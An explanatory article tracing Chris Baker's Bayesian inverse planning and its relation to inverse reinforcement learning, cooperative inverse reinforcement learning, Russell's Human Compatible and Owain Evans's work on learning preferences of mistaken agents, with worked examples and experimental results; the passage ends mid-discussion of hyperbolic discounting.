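# Chris L. Baker's inverse planning and its influence on inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

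## Inferring goals from actions: inverse reinforcement learning and Baker's inverse planning

Inverse planning is a theory of how people work out what someone else wants by watching what that person does. Chris L. Baker, a cognitive scientist, developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 2000s with Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. They proposed that an observer assumes other people plan more or less rationally, and reasons backwards from their actions to the goal that would explain them. This ability is part of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states.

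Many computer scientists would like AI systems to learn what people value instead of pursuing a fixed objective written by a programmer, an aim called value learning. One of its main tools, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), uses much the same mathematics as inverse planning, but it is older, and Baker cites it. The 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot must find out what its human partner wants, does not cite Baker. Baker's documented influence is in a 2017 follow-up to that paper and in Owain Evans's research on inferring preferences.

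### The reward as an unknown

Both lines of work describe behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice. For a mouse in a maze with cheese in one corner, the states are the squares the mouse can occupy, and the actions are steps to neighbouring squares. The MDP also gives the probability of reaching each possible next state from each state and action. The mouse might always land where it steps, or, on a slippery floor, a step north might take it east one time in ten. Finally, the MDP specifies rewards or costs, such as a cost of 1 for every step until the mouse reaches the cheese.

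The reward function assigns these numbers to states or actions and represents what the mouse wants. Moving the cheese changes the reward function but not the maze. A policy specifies which action the mouse takes in each square, or the probability of each action. Ordinary planning starts with the reward function and finds a good policy. In the inverse problem, an observer sees only the mouse's steps and has to infer where the cheese is.

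Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, posed this problem in 1998. Work on reinforcement learning usually took the reward function as given, but Russell pointed out that for animals and people it is unknown, and scientists have to find it by study. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates the definition: given measurements of an agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of its environment, determine the reward function that the agent is optimising.

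Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned the question into mathematics. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and discovering what a natural system is optimising. They began by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) sets out the condition. Label the actions so that the policy picks action 1 in every state. Write P₁ for the table of transition chances under action 1, Pₐ for the same table under some other action a, R for the list of rewards by state, I for the identity matrix, and γ for a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

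(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry. The part (I − γP₁)⁻¹R lists the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each state if it keeps to the policy. The part in front compares where action 1 leads with where action a leads. In words, no single departure from the policy would pay.

If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any policy. A mouse that runs straight to the cheese and a mouse that runs in circles are both behaving optimally if nothing matters to either of them. The condition also holds for any policy if the reward is the same in every square. Many reward functions can therefore fit the same policy. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy and treat it as a key issue for each of their three algorithms.

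To choose among the candidates, they favoured reward functions that make the observed action much better than the next best, with a cap on the size of the rewards, and that keep rewards small, with most states at zero. Linear programming can efficiently find the reward function that best meets these criteria. The criteria are sensible, but they come from the researcher's taste for clear and simple rewards, not from the behaviour.

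A second difficulty was that the condition assumes the demonstrator never errs, so a single wrong turn by the mouse rules out its true reward function. The Gradient notes that Ng and Russell themselves listed suboptimal behaviour among the important problems left to solve.

### Baker's algorithm

Baker came to the same inverse problem from experiments on infants. In one, by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. The experimenters then moved the obstacle out of the way. Infants looked longer when the circle still took the curved route than when it went straight, as if they had expected the efficient path. Infants who had first seen the curved route with no obstacle in the way showed no such preference.

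Gergely and Csibra described the infant's reasoning as something close to deduction from a principle of rationality, the expectation that agents take efficient means to their ends. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe objected in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, a paper for the 2005 NIPS machine learning conference, that deduction cannot identify an agent's goal because too many goals are consistent with any stretch of behaviour. They kept the principle and made it probabilistic. The resulting procedure has five steps.

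The observer first lists the goals possible in the environment and gives each a prior probability. In the 2005 model, the prior favours simple goals, such as reaching the cheese, over complex ones, such as reaching the cheese by way of a particular spot.

The observer then solves the agent's planning problem for each goal. A move costs its own length (1 for a straight step, √2 for a diagonal one), standing still costs 1, and there are no further costs once the agent reaches the goal. A standard algorithm, value iteration, uses these costs to compute Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. This value is the negative of the agent's expected total cost from there on.

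The third step turns values into behaviour. The agent picks each action with probability

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)),

a formula with the name softmax. It makes better actions likelier without making them certain, and is the core of what later authors call the noisily rational, or Boltzmann, model. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β goes to infinity it becomes perfect.

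The fourth step is Bayes' rule. After the observer has seen some actions, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of those actions under that goal. The fifth step is prediction. To forecast what the agent will do next, or in a changed maze, the observer makes a forecast under each goal and averages the forecasts, weighting each by the goal's updated probability.

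Suppose an agent at a junction can go left or right, and an observer initially considers goals A and B equally likely. If the goal is A, going left is worth −4 and going right −6; if the goal is B, the values are reversed. With β = 1, an agent heading for A goes left with probability e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) = 0.88, and an agent heading for B goes left with probability 0.12. If the observer sees the agent take one step to the left, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.88. The same step gives A a probability of 0.73 with β = 0.5 and 0.98 with β = 2, because an observer who assumes a lower β expects the agent to be more careless and so learns less from each move.

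The result also depends on the prior. If the observer had started out 90 per cent sure of B, one step left at β = 1 would raise the probability of A only to 0.45. If a second junction with the same values lies ahead, the observer with equal priors should expect the agent to go left there with probability 0.79, the average of 0.88 and 0.12 weighted by the updated probabilities of A and B.

Noise also reduces degeneracy. Under the softmax rule, a reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so the agent should wander at random. A mouse that heads steadily for one corner is evidence against that reward. Some ambiguity remains because doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged, so behaviour in one setting cannot distinguish an agent with weak preferences from one that chooses carelessly. Baker avoids this problem by fixing the costs in advance.

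The planning step lets the method cope with new surroundings. Earlier statistical models of goal recognition learned, from many examples, which actions go with which goals. Baker and colleagues pointed out that these learned links fail when someone moves a wall. An observer who knows the goal and can plan needs no new examples to predict the actions.

### Tests on human observers

In the 2005 paper's one small experiment, sixteen people watched a mouse run to its cheese. Some sequences of runs suggested a detour through an unmarked spot in the middle of the box, and the viewers grew more confident of the detour with each run, as the model predicted. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) used the term "Boltzmann policy" for the choice rule and compared the model with people's ratings at values of β from 0.25 to 4. *Action understanding as inverse planning*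 (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) contains the fullest test.

They open with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, and runs back the other way. She may just be erratic, she may have changed her mind, or she may have had an errand to finish first. Each explanation corresponds to a model with a different prior over goals. In the single-goal model, the agent has one fixed destination and every detour is noise. In the changing-goal model, the destination can switch between moves, and in the subgoal model, the agent can stop on the way. They also tested a rival heuristic, under which the goal is probably whatever the agent has most recently moved towards. The table shows how well each correlates with participants' average ratings, with cross-validation to guard against overfitting.

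| Model | Experiment 1: goal so far | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier point | Experiment 3: next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched 99 short animations of an "alien", a small circle moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Three squares, marked A, B and C, were its possible goals. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. Each animation paused partway, and the viewer chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it.

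The changing-goal model had the highest correlation, 0.97, but the heuristic reached 0.96, a very small though statistically significant difference (p = 0.032). On most trials the alien's last move points to the same goal as its whole path, so a high correlation over all 99 animations is weak evidence that people integrate the whole path.

The better evidence comes from trials where the changing-goal model and the heuristic make different predictions. In some of these, the alien walked around the wall although it could have gone through the gap, and then made a move that fit goals A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have used the gap. The changing-goal model reproduced this, but the heuristic rated the two goals about equally likely. All of the heuristic's large errors occurred in trials with a gap, at this point on the path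 and the next.

Baker and colleagues built the heuristic as an extreme case of the changing-goal model, where the goal can change arbitrarily after every move. It therefore scores the latest move with the same planning calculation. Comparing other models with this heuristic tests whether people remember the earlier path, but gives weaker evidence of whether they need a model of planning.

The single-goal model fitted best at β = 0.5, because it treats every detour as noise, while the changing-goal model fitted best at β = 2. So how irrational an agent looks depends on which goals the observer considers.

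The second experiment separated the models much more clearly. Another 16 people saw 95 displays, each with a complete path, and judged which goal the alien had in mind at a marked earlier point. A model with a constant goal makes the same prediction for every point on a path, but people's judgments changed along the path. The single-goal and subgoal models fell below 0.6, while the changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the heuristic still reached 0.91.

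In the third experiment, 23 people watched up to four runs by the same alien and then rated two possible routes from a new starting place, one direct and one through a suspected stop. The runs varied in whether they were direct, whether a wall was present, and how far out of the way the stop lay. People inferred a stop when the alien repeatedly bent its path through one spot for no visible reason, but not when the wall explained the bend. Only the subgoal model matched their judgments. The single-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model and the heuristic, which had to be extended for this task, treated each apparent stop as an arbitrary change of goal and so predicted more such changes.

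A different model matched people's ratings best in the third experiment, which could suggest that the preferred model was chosen after the fact. Baker and colleagues partly addressed this concern by calculating how well each model explained the alien's movements, without using the human ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the movements also best matched the ratings. An ideal observer choosing among the models would therefore have switched between them just as the participants seem to have done. The samples were still small, the ratings were averaged over each group, and the only actions studied were a dot's movements in a maze. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether the results hold outside the laboratory.

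### Explaining a judgement and recovering a reward

Beginning in 2005, Baker and colleagues' papers document the influence of IRL, a computer science method, on their work in psychology. That year they cited Ng and Russell, called IRL and a related method "perhaps closest to how people reason with the intentional stance" (Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent), and described their own framework as similar in spirit. Their 2007 paper does not cite Ng and Russell, but the 2009 paper does, and it gives "inverse reinforcement learning" as another name for inverse planning and lists it as a keyword.

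Baker and colleagues borrowed the structure of the problem from inverse reinforcement learning but had a different purpose. Ng and Russell want to recover the agent's actual reward function, whereas Baker wants to explain what an observer will conclude, even if the observer is wrong. If people watching the maze all judged that the alien was heading for A, a model that infers A has succeeded, wherever the alien was going. Baker and colleagues therefore complained that earlier models based on rationality had never been compared with human judgements.

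The good fit of the softmax rule in these experiments is therefore evidence about what observers assume, and only indirectly about how people act. The 2009 paper says that human action may be irrational in many situations, and that the mind's model of other people may be simpler than the people themselves. Anyone who uses the rule to infer real preferences from real behaviour needs separate evidence that people follow it.

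The two approaches also consider different hypotheses. Ng and Russell's form of IRL allows any assignment of numbers to states, so many reward functions fit the same behavior. Baker's observer considers a short list of goals that people naturally attribute to each other: places to reach, places to pass through, and goals that change along the way. In an MDP, each goal is a reward function with a particular shape, so the list amounts to a strong prior over reward functions. The 2009 models also assume that the agent knows the whole maze, while Baker's later work infers beliefs along with desires.

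### Where the softmax rule comes from

The formula for the choice rule goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that people choose each option with a probability equal to its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If an option's weight is exp(β × its value), Luce's rule becomes softmax. The name "Boltzmann" comes from physics, where the same exponential form gives the probability of finding a system in a state with a given energy, and β corresponds to one over the temperature. None of Baker's three papers cites Luce, so this history of the formula is not evidence that Baker read him.

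Two well-known IRL methods adopted exponential rules soon after Baker's 2005 paper. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir put a prior over reward functions and updated it by Bayes' rule, assuming that the demonstrator chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q*), where Q* is the value of the action if the agent acts perfectly from then on. Baker's 2005 rule is nearly the same, except that its Q already allows for the agent's future mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of theirs that finds the most probable reward function under one particular prior when the demonstrator is perfect. Their main tests used simulated agents in random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, where they knew the true reward and could measure the error in their estimate, a measurement with no counterpart in Baker's experiments.

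In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths. When each move has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to exp(its total reward). They derived this from the principle of maximum entropy, choosing the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrator's average behaviour and adds no further preferences.

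Their example shows why it matters whether a rule assigns probabilities to whole paths or to single actions. Three equally good routes lead from one place to another, and two of them share their first stretch. The path rule gives each route a third of the traffic. The action rule splits the traffic evenly at the first fork, so the separate route gets half and the other two get a quarter each. The action rule also gives different shares on the return trip, although the routes are the same.

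Ziebart and colleagues tested both rules on over 100,000 miles of trips by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The path model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3 per cent for the action model. The path model also assigned a higher probability to the drivers' actual routes. The gain in route matching was significant but modest, so per-action softmax describes at least this kind of human choice tolerably well. Maximum causal entropy IRL, a later relative of the path model, had become the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

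Baker's rule was in print before either of these, but that does not show it influenced them. Ramachandran and Amir credit no one for their exponential, saying only that it fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with". Ziebart and colleagues credit the maximum entropy principle to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and the action-by-action rule to Ramachandran and Amir and to another 2007 paper, by Neu and Szepesvári. Their formulas parallel Baker's, which is unsurprising, since an exponential is among the simplest ways to let a rational agent make mistakes.

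## Noisily rational humans in assistance games and in Human Compatible

In the IRL methods described so far, a machine watches a person act. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, four Berkeley researchers, including Russell, argue that this is the wrong arrangement for a machine whose job is to help (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). They find two flaws in the obvious approach, in which a robot observes a person, infers the person's reward function by IRL, and then acts on it.

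The first problem arises if the robot adopts the human's reward function as its own. A robot that learns from watching someone in the morning that this person wants coffee will then try to get coffee for itself. The remedy is to give the robot the fixed objective of maximising the human's reward and let it learn what that reward is.

The second flaw, which is harder to repair, is that IRL assumes the person is simply doing the task efficiently. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A person who wanted the robot to take over would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup under supervision. These are not efficient ways to make coffee, so standard IRL does not account for them.

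### The game and the robot's belief

A CIRL game, also known as an assistance game, is an MDP with two players, a human and a robot, each with its own set of actions. The game has a set of possible reward functions, each labelled by a parameter θ, and a prior probability for each θ. At the start, the initial state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human sees θ. In every round, both players see the current state and choose an action, and each then sees what the other did. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

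The human and the robot share a reward, and both earn more when the robot knows more about θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn without being instructed to. An earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues also had a helper who does not know the human's goal, but they treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this leaves out the human's incentive to teach.

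Games with private information are usually very hard to solve because each player may have to reason about everything the other has seen. In a CIRL game, only θ is private. The robot needs the past only for what it reveals about θ, which it can summarize in its belief, the probability it assigns to each possible θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot needs only the current state and this belief.

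Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ and gives each player a rule to follow. The human's rule lists an action for every θ the human might have. The coordinator's task is then an ordinary partially observable MDP (POMDP), a planning problem for one decision-maker who cannot see the whole state. The proof therefore assumes that the human and robot can agree on their policies before the game begins, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

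### Paperclips and staples

A small example shows why an efficient demonstration can be the wrong one. A human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

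A human who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5. A robot that expects this and sees two staples concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Since it will learn nothing more, it does best to act as if θ were 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each.

For a human with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9, while if the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 by making one of each and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

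The same trade is worthwhile for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. At the lower limit a staple is worth 51/92, so two staples followed by 90 more are worth 51 in total, the same as one of each followed by 50 of each. In the optimal solution the robot expects this behaviour, so when it sees one of each it infers only that θ lies in that range, and it still makes 50 of each.

So even a human who knows the robot is running IRL does better by breaking IRL's assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach well, rather than those that earn the most reward at the time.

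### A useful amount of assumed noise

They tested the idea on a grid where some regions were worth more than others. For the first half of the time, a simulated human steered the robot. The robot inferred the rewards by maximum-entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random starting point. The simulated human was either an expert, who maximised reward during the demonstration, or a teacher, who also tried to make the path resemble what the robot would expect from someone with the true θ.

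In one example the map has two good regions. The expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the robot learns where the maximum is and little else. The teacher visits both, and the robot's estimate of the rewards across the map is much more accurate. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, based on either 3 or 10 features of the map, the teacher did better than the expert on every measure, including the main one, regret, which is the reward the robot loses by acting on its estimate instead of the true reward function.

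Another experiment varied the β the robot assumed when interpreting the teacher's path. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value. At β = 0, the robot treats every path as random and learns nothing. At a very high β, it expects the single best path, and since many reward functions share the same best path, the teacher cannot show the robot which of them is right.

The assumption of noise helped in this experiment even though the teacher was not careless, because it gave the teacher more ways to convey a reward function, including its second-best regions. An intermediate β can therefore be useful to a robot whether or not it describes how people err. The experiment had no human participants, so it gives no evidence about human error.

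For the "noisily expert" human, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit Ramachandran and Amir and Ziebart and colleagues, not Baker.

### Legible motion

Baker's ideas could have reached the CIRL paper indirectly, through earlier research by its second author, Anca Dragan, on the reverse problem of making a robot's goal easy for a person to infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe their method for choosing demonstrations as analogous to this kind of work and cite Dragan and Srinivasa's *Generating Legible Motion* (2013).

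Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. An observer would expect it to take the direct path, but much of that path fits either object. A path that swings out to one side is less efficient but makes the goal clear sooner. To find such paths, Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer. In their model, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−wasted cost), where the wasted cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the minimum cost of reaching the goal from there, minus the minimum cost of reaching it from the start. Their algorithm then adjusts the path to raise the probability of the true goal, with more weight on the early part.

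This is Baker's kind of goal inference in the other direction, but the 2013 paper cites none of his work. Dragan and Srinivasa build on Gergely and Csibra's principle of rational action, which was also Baker's starting point, and on the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues.

A year later, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) combined that paper with another from 2013 in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, and this time they cited Baker's 2009 paper, twice. They write that their models "echo" earlier work on inverse planning, and that their use of Bayes' rule is in line with Baker's account. Both remarks acknowledge a resemblance but don't say that the method came from Baker. They do show that Dragan knew of Baker's work two years before the CIRL paper.

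The 2013 experiments also found a limit to the observer model. Under its formula, the robot's goal becomes clearer the more the robot exaggerates its motion. Dragan and Srinivasa showed videos of a moving point to people recruited online and asked them to stop the video once they were confident of the goal. In 297 usable responses, exaggeration helped up to a certain level and then brought no further gain. A follow-up with 90 people asked for a judgement halfway along the path. Those who saw the most extreme path were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The model did not include "neither" as a hypothesis, so its observer has to pick a goal from a fixed list however strange the behaviour, while people can reject every goal on the list.

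### Baker's citation and the cooking test

The documented link between Baker and CIRL is *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), whose ten authors include Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths. The paper uses the Boltzmann model of human choice and cites a 2014 chapter by Baker and Tenenbaum, *Modeling Human Plan Recognition Using Bayesian Theory of Mind*, as the model's source. It cites Luce for the more general choice rule.

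Fisac and colleagues wanted a solution to the CIRL game that does not need a perfectly rational human. This is difficult because the robot has beliefs about what the human wants, the human has beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on without end. The 2016 solution avoids this regress only if both players are rational and agree on their policies in advance. Fisac and colleagues found another way to avoid it in Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths's research on teaching, where the teacher's choice of example and the learner's interpretation of it have to fit each other.

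In their version the human sees the robot's move and then chooses by the Boltzmann rule. The robot knows this, updates its belief about θ accordingly, and takes the action with the highest expected Q under that belief. This is close to Baker's observer, except that Q is now the best result the team can expect, given the true θ and the robot's current belief, rather than the value of a step to an agent acting alone. A human action that does nothing for the task can have a high Q because of what the robot learns from it.

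This makes the calculation circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the values of all the actions. Fisac and colleagues look for values and interpretations that are consistent with each other, starting at the last turn and working backwards.

Their test is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Human and robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one case the human wants soup and the robot starts by believing the goal is salad. On the second turn the human waits. Someone who wanted salad and was trying to be understood would have added spinach, so a robot that expects to be taught concludes the meal is soup. A robot running standard IRL assumes the human behaves as if the robot already knew the recipe. It sees the same actions but fails to infer soup,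 and they do not complete the meal.

With four possible recipes, and a robot that begins with no preference among them, the team cooked the right meal with these probabilities:

| Simulated human | Standard IRL | CIRL |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

With CIRL, a human at β = 2.5 does about as well as a perfectly rational human does with standard IRL. At β = 1, the human is so erratic that teaching hardly helps.

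Fisac and colleagues call this the first formal analysis of value alignment grounded in "empirically validated cognitive models". However, Baker's experiments validated the choice rule as a model of how observers interpret actions, not of how people choose them. Luce's rule is separately established as a model of choice, but the cooking test adds no evidence for it, because the simulated human follows the same formula that the robot uses to interpret the human's actions. The test measures how much the robot gains from expecting to be taught when its model of the human is right.

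There may also be more than one consistent solution. Suppose a human can press a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. The red button could stand for either object, as long as both players follow the same convention. People tend to settle on the obvious one, where red means red. Fisac and colleagues leave giving robots the same ability to later research.

### The rationality objection

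In the 2016 solution to assistance games, the robot's policy is optimal only if the human always picks the best action, and people don't always do that. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) raise this serious objection in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their co-authors include Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Fisac, so the paper's answer comes from proponents of assistance games.

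Malik and colleagues begin with a faster algorithm. The coordinator in the 2016 proof has to consider every rule the human might follow, and with three possible actions there are 3⁴ = 81 rules for four recipes and 729 for six. They noticed that this search is unnecessary because, at each point in planning, the algorithm already has the robot's intended response to every human action and can calculate directly what each action is worth to a human with a given θ. On a cooking problem with three recipes, this cut the computing time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four or more recipes the old method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the six-recipe problem in about 0.3 seconds.

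Once the algorithm has these values, it no longer has to assume that the human takes the action with the highest value. It can use any rule that gives the probability of each action as a function of the values. The main example is the Boltzmann rule, the only one Fisac and colleagues had allowed.

Malik and colleagues then varied both the simulated human and the robot's model of the human. When the human chose actions with the robot's learning in mind, the pair made the right recipe more than 90 per cent of the time, even if the human was noisy. When the human acted as if alone, the success rate was about 70 per cent for a rational human and 40 per cent for a noisy one. In these simulations, success depended more on whether the human taught the robot than on whether the human was noisy. In a pilot study with real people, which they call "very preliminary", Malik and colleagues found some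 signs that people teach a robot partner.

This is a good reply for random mistakes, but it still requires the robot to know the rule that turns values into actions. The values must also be correct, which requires the human to forecast correctly what the robot will do next. If someone is wrong about where an action leads, the error is in the values they assign to actions rather than random noise in their choices, and the new algorithm doesn't account for that kind of error.

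### Human Compatible

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues for this approach to a general audience. Russell describes the standard way to build AI as giving a machine an objective to optimise, which becomes dangerous when the machine is capable and the objective is wrong. Russell proposes three principles instead: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell intends these principles as a guide for researchers, not as laws for the machines to obey.

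The second principle is the main safeguard. It gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, because a machine that is uncertain of its objective can treat the attempt as evidence that it is doing something wrong. A machine that is certain of its objective has no such reason.

Russell gives two reasons for relying on behaviour. First, it is probably meaningless to say that a preference exists if it would make no difference to any choice a person might face, real or hypothetical. Second, a machine has to learn what people want in order to be useful to them. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the three principles and adds that people cannot necessarily put their values and needs into words.

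A machine can learn from behaviour without copying it. Russell imagines an official who takes bribes because his salary will not pay for his children's university education. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and look for a harmless way to help. It has to separate the goal from the means, as Baker's observers do when they interpret a detour.

The index of *Human Compatible* has no entry for Baker, and the book's resemblance to his work is only a parallel. Its ideas can be traced to IRL and CIRL, both of which Russell helped to create, without reference to Baker.

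Russell acknowledges that people's imperfect rationality comes between what they prefer and what they choose, so a machine has to allow for it before treating choices as evidence of preferences. Yet the book's main analysis of assistance games usually assumes a rational human. Russell compares this to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, which is false but often close enough, but adds that the rationality assumption is probably much worse because people "are not even close to being rational". The results still hold when behaviour is somewhat random, but Russell wrote that it was far from clear what would happen with the other complexities of real people. In a note to a later chapter, Russell says the field lacks a model of how preferences, both explicit and implicit, generate behaviour.

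## Learning the preferences of mistaken and inconsistent people

The noisily rational model allows for random slips, but many human errors are not random. People act on false beliefs, and they give in to temptations they had planned to resist. Baker turned to false beliefs after the maze experiments, in which the alien always knew the whole maze. Baker's doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds it locked.

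An observer who assumes Harold knew the library was closed has to conclude that he wanted a walk or wanted to be outside a closed library, while one who allows for a mistake can say that he wanted a book and thought the library was open. Details can make one explanation more likely than another. If Harold turns up after hours with a book due back tomorrow, he probably knows the library is closed and is heading for the drop box.

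In the earlier junction example, one step left at β = 1 made goal A 88 per cent likely. If the agent is mistaken about which side each goal is on, the same step makes B 88 per cent likely. An observer who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this mistake should put A at 73 per cent. If the observer thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the observer learns nothing about the agent's goal from the step.

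### The food trucks

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used a story about a graduate student looking for lunch to test how people judge beliefs and desires together. They first presented the work in a 2011 conference paper, and Baker's thesis and a 2017 paper continue it. The student leaves the office to find a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but it has only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to eat Korean food. Most viewers can work out that the student was hoping for the Mexican truck, which never appears.

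The model behind this inference replaces the MDP with a POMDP, since the building blocks part of the student's view. The student starts with a probability for each arrangement of trucks and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever a parking spot comes into view. Each action has a reward of −1, and eating at a truck has a reward that depends on how much the student likes that truck. The student chooses actions by the softmax rule, using values that depend on both the current belief and the location. The observer runs this model for many combinations of initial belief and liking, and weights each combination by how well it predicts the student's path.

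Seventeen people from MIT's pool of volunteers took part, and Baker excluded one who misunderstood the instructions. Participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially expected to find in the hidden spot. Baker compared their average ratings with the output of the full model and two reduced ones. In the first reduced model the student knows where every truck is, and in the second the student has beliefs but never updates them.

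| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Student knows everything | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Student never updates beliefs | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The desire column matters most for preference learning. The student's beliefs affect the path, so a model that leaves out false beliefs also does worse at explaining what people think the student wants. However, the analysis covers only 54 of the 78 animations, because many participants found it confusing to give ratings partway along a path. The fit is also looser for beliefs than for desires. Baker finds this unsurprising, because a hand moving towards a glass shows that someone wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it.

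### From *Help or Hinder* to preference learning

Owain Evans is the most direct personal link between Baker and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Evans co-authored *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009), which applied inverse planning to social goals. In its animations, a large agent and a small one move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent may want to reach one of these objects, or to help or hinder the small agent. A helper's reward is the small agent's expected reward multiplied by a positive number, minus the cost of the helper's own actions. For a hinderer, the number is negative.

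Twenty adults judged the large agent's goal in 96 clips. The inverse planning model's correlation with their judgements was 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model that used only visual cues such as distance and speed. The gap was wider for telling helping from hindering, where the correlations were 0.73 and 0.44. Pushing someone, moving a boulder and stepping aside can all be ways of helping, but they share no simple visual cue.

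Ullman, Evans and their colleagues assumed that their agents knew how the maze really worked, and called this a simplification. Evans later dropped that assumption. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman tried to infer what people value from choices that may result from false beliefs or weak resolve. They call their method "Bayesian inverse planning" and cite Baker's 2009 paper for it. They also cite *Help or Hinder* and two of Baker's papers on inferring beliefs. Their funding included a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI.

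### The doughnut shop and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues object to treating every departure from the best action as noise. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same "error" thousands of times, and a model that allows only for random errors will infer that this person likes smoking.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" keeps the softmax rule but changes the values that go into it. As in Baker's model, the agent has a probability distribution over possible states of the world, which may be wrong. The agent may also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how strongly the agent discounts. Such an agent may take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, it takes the $100 instead.

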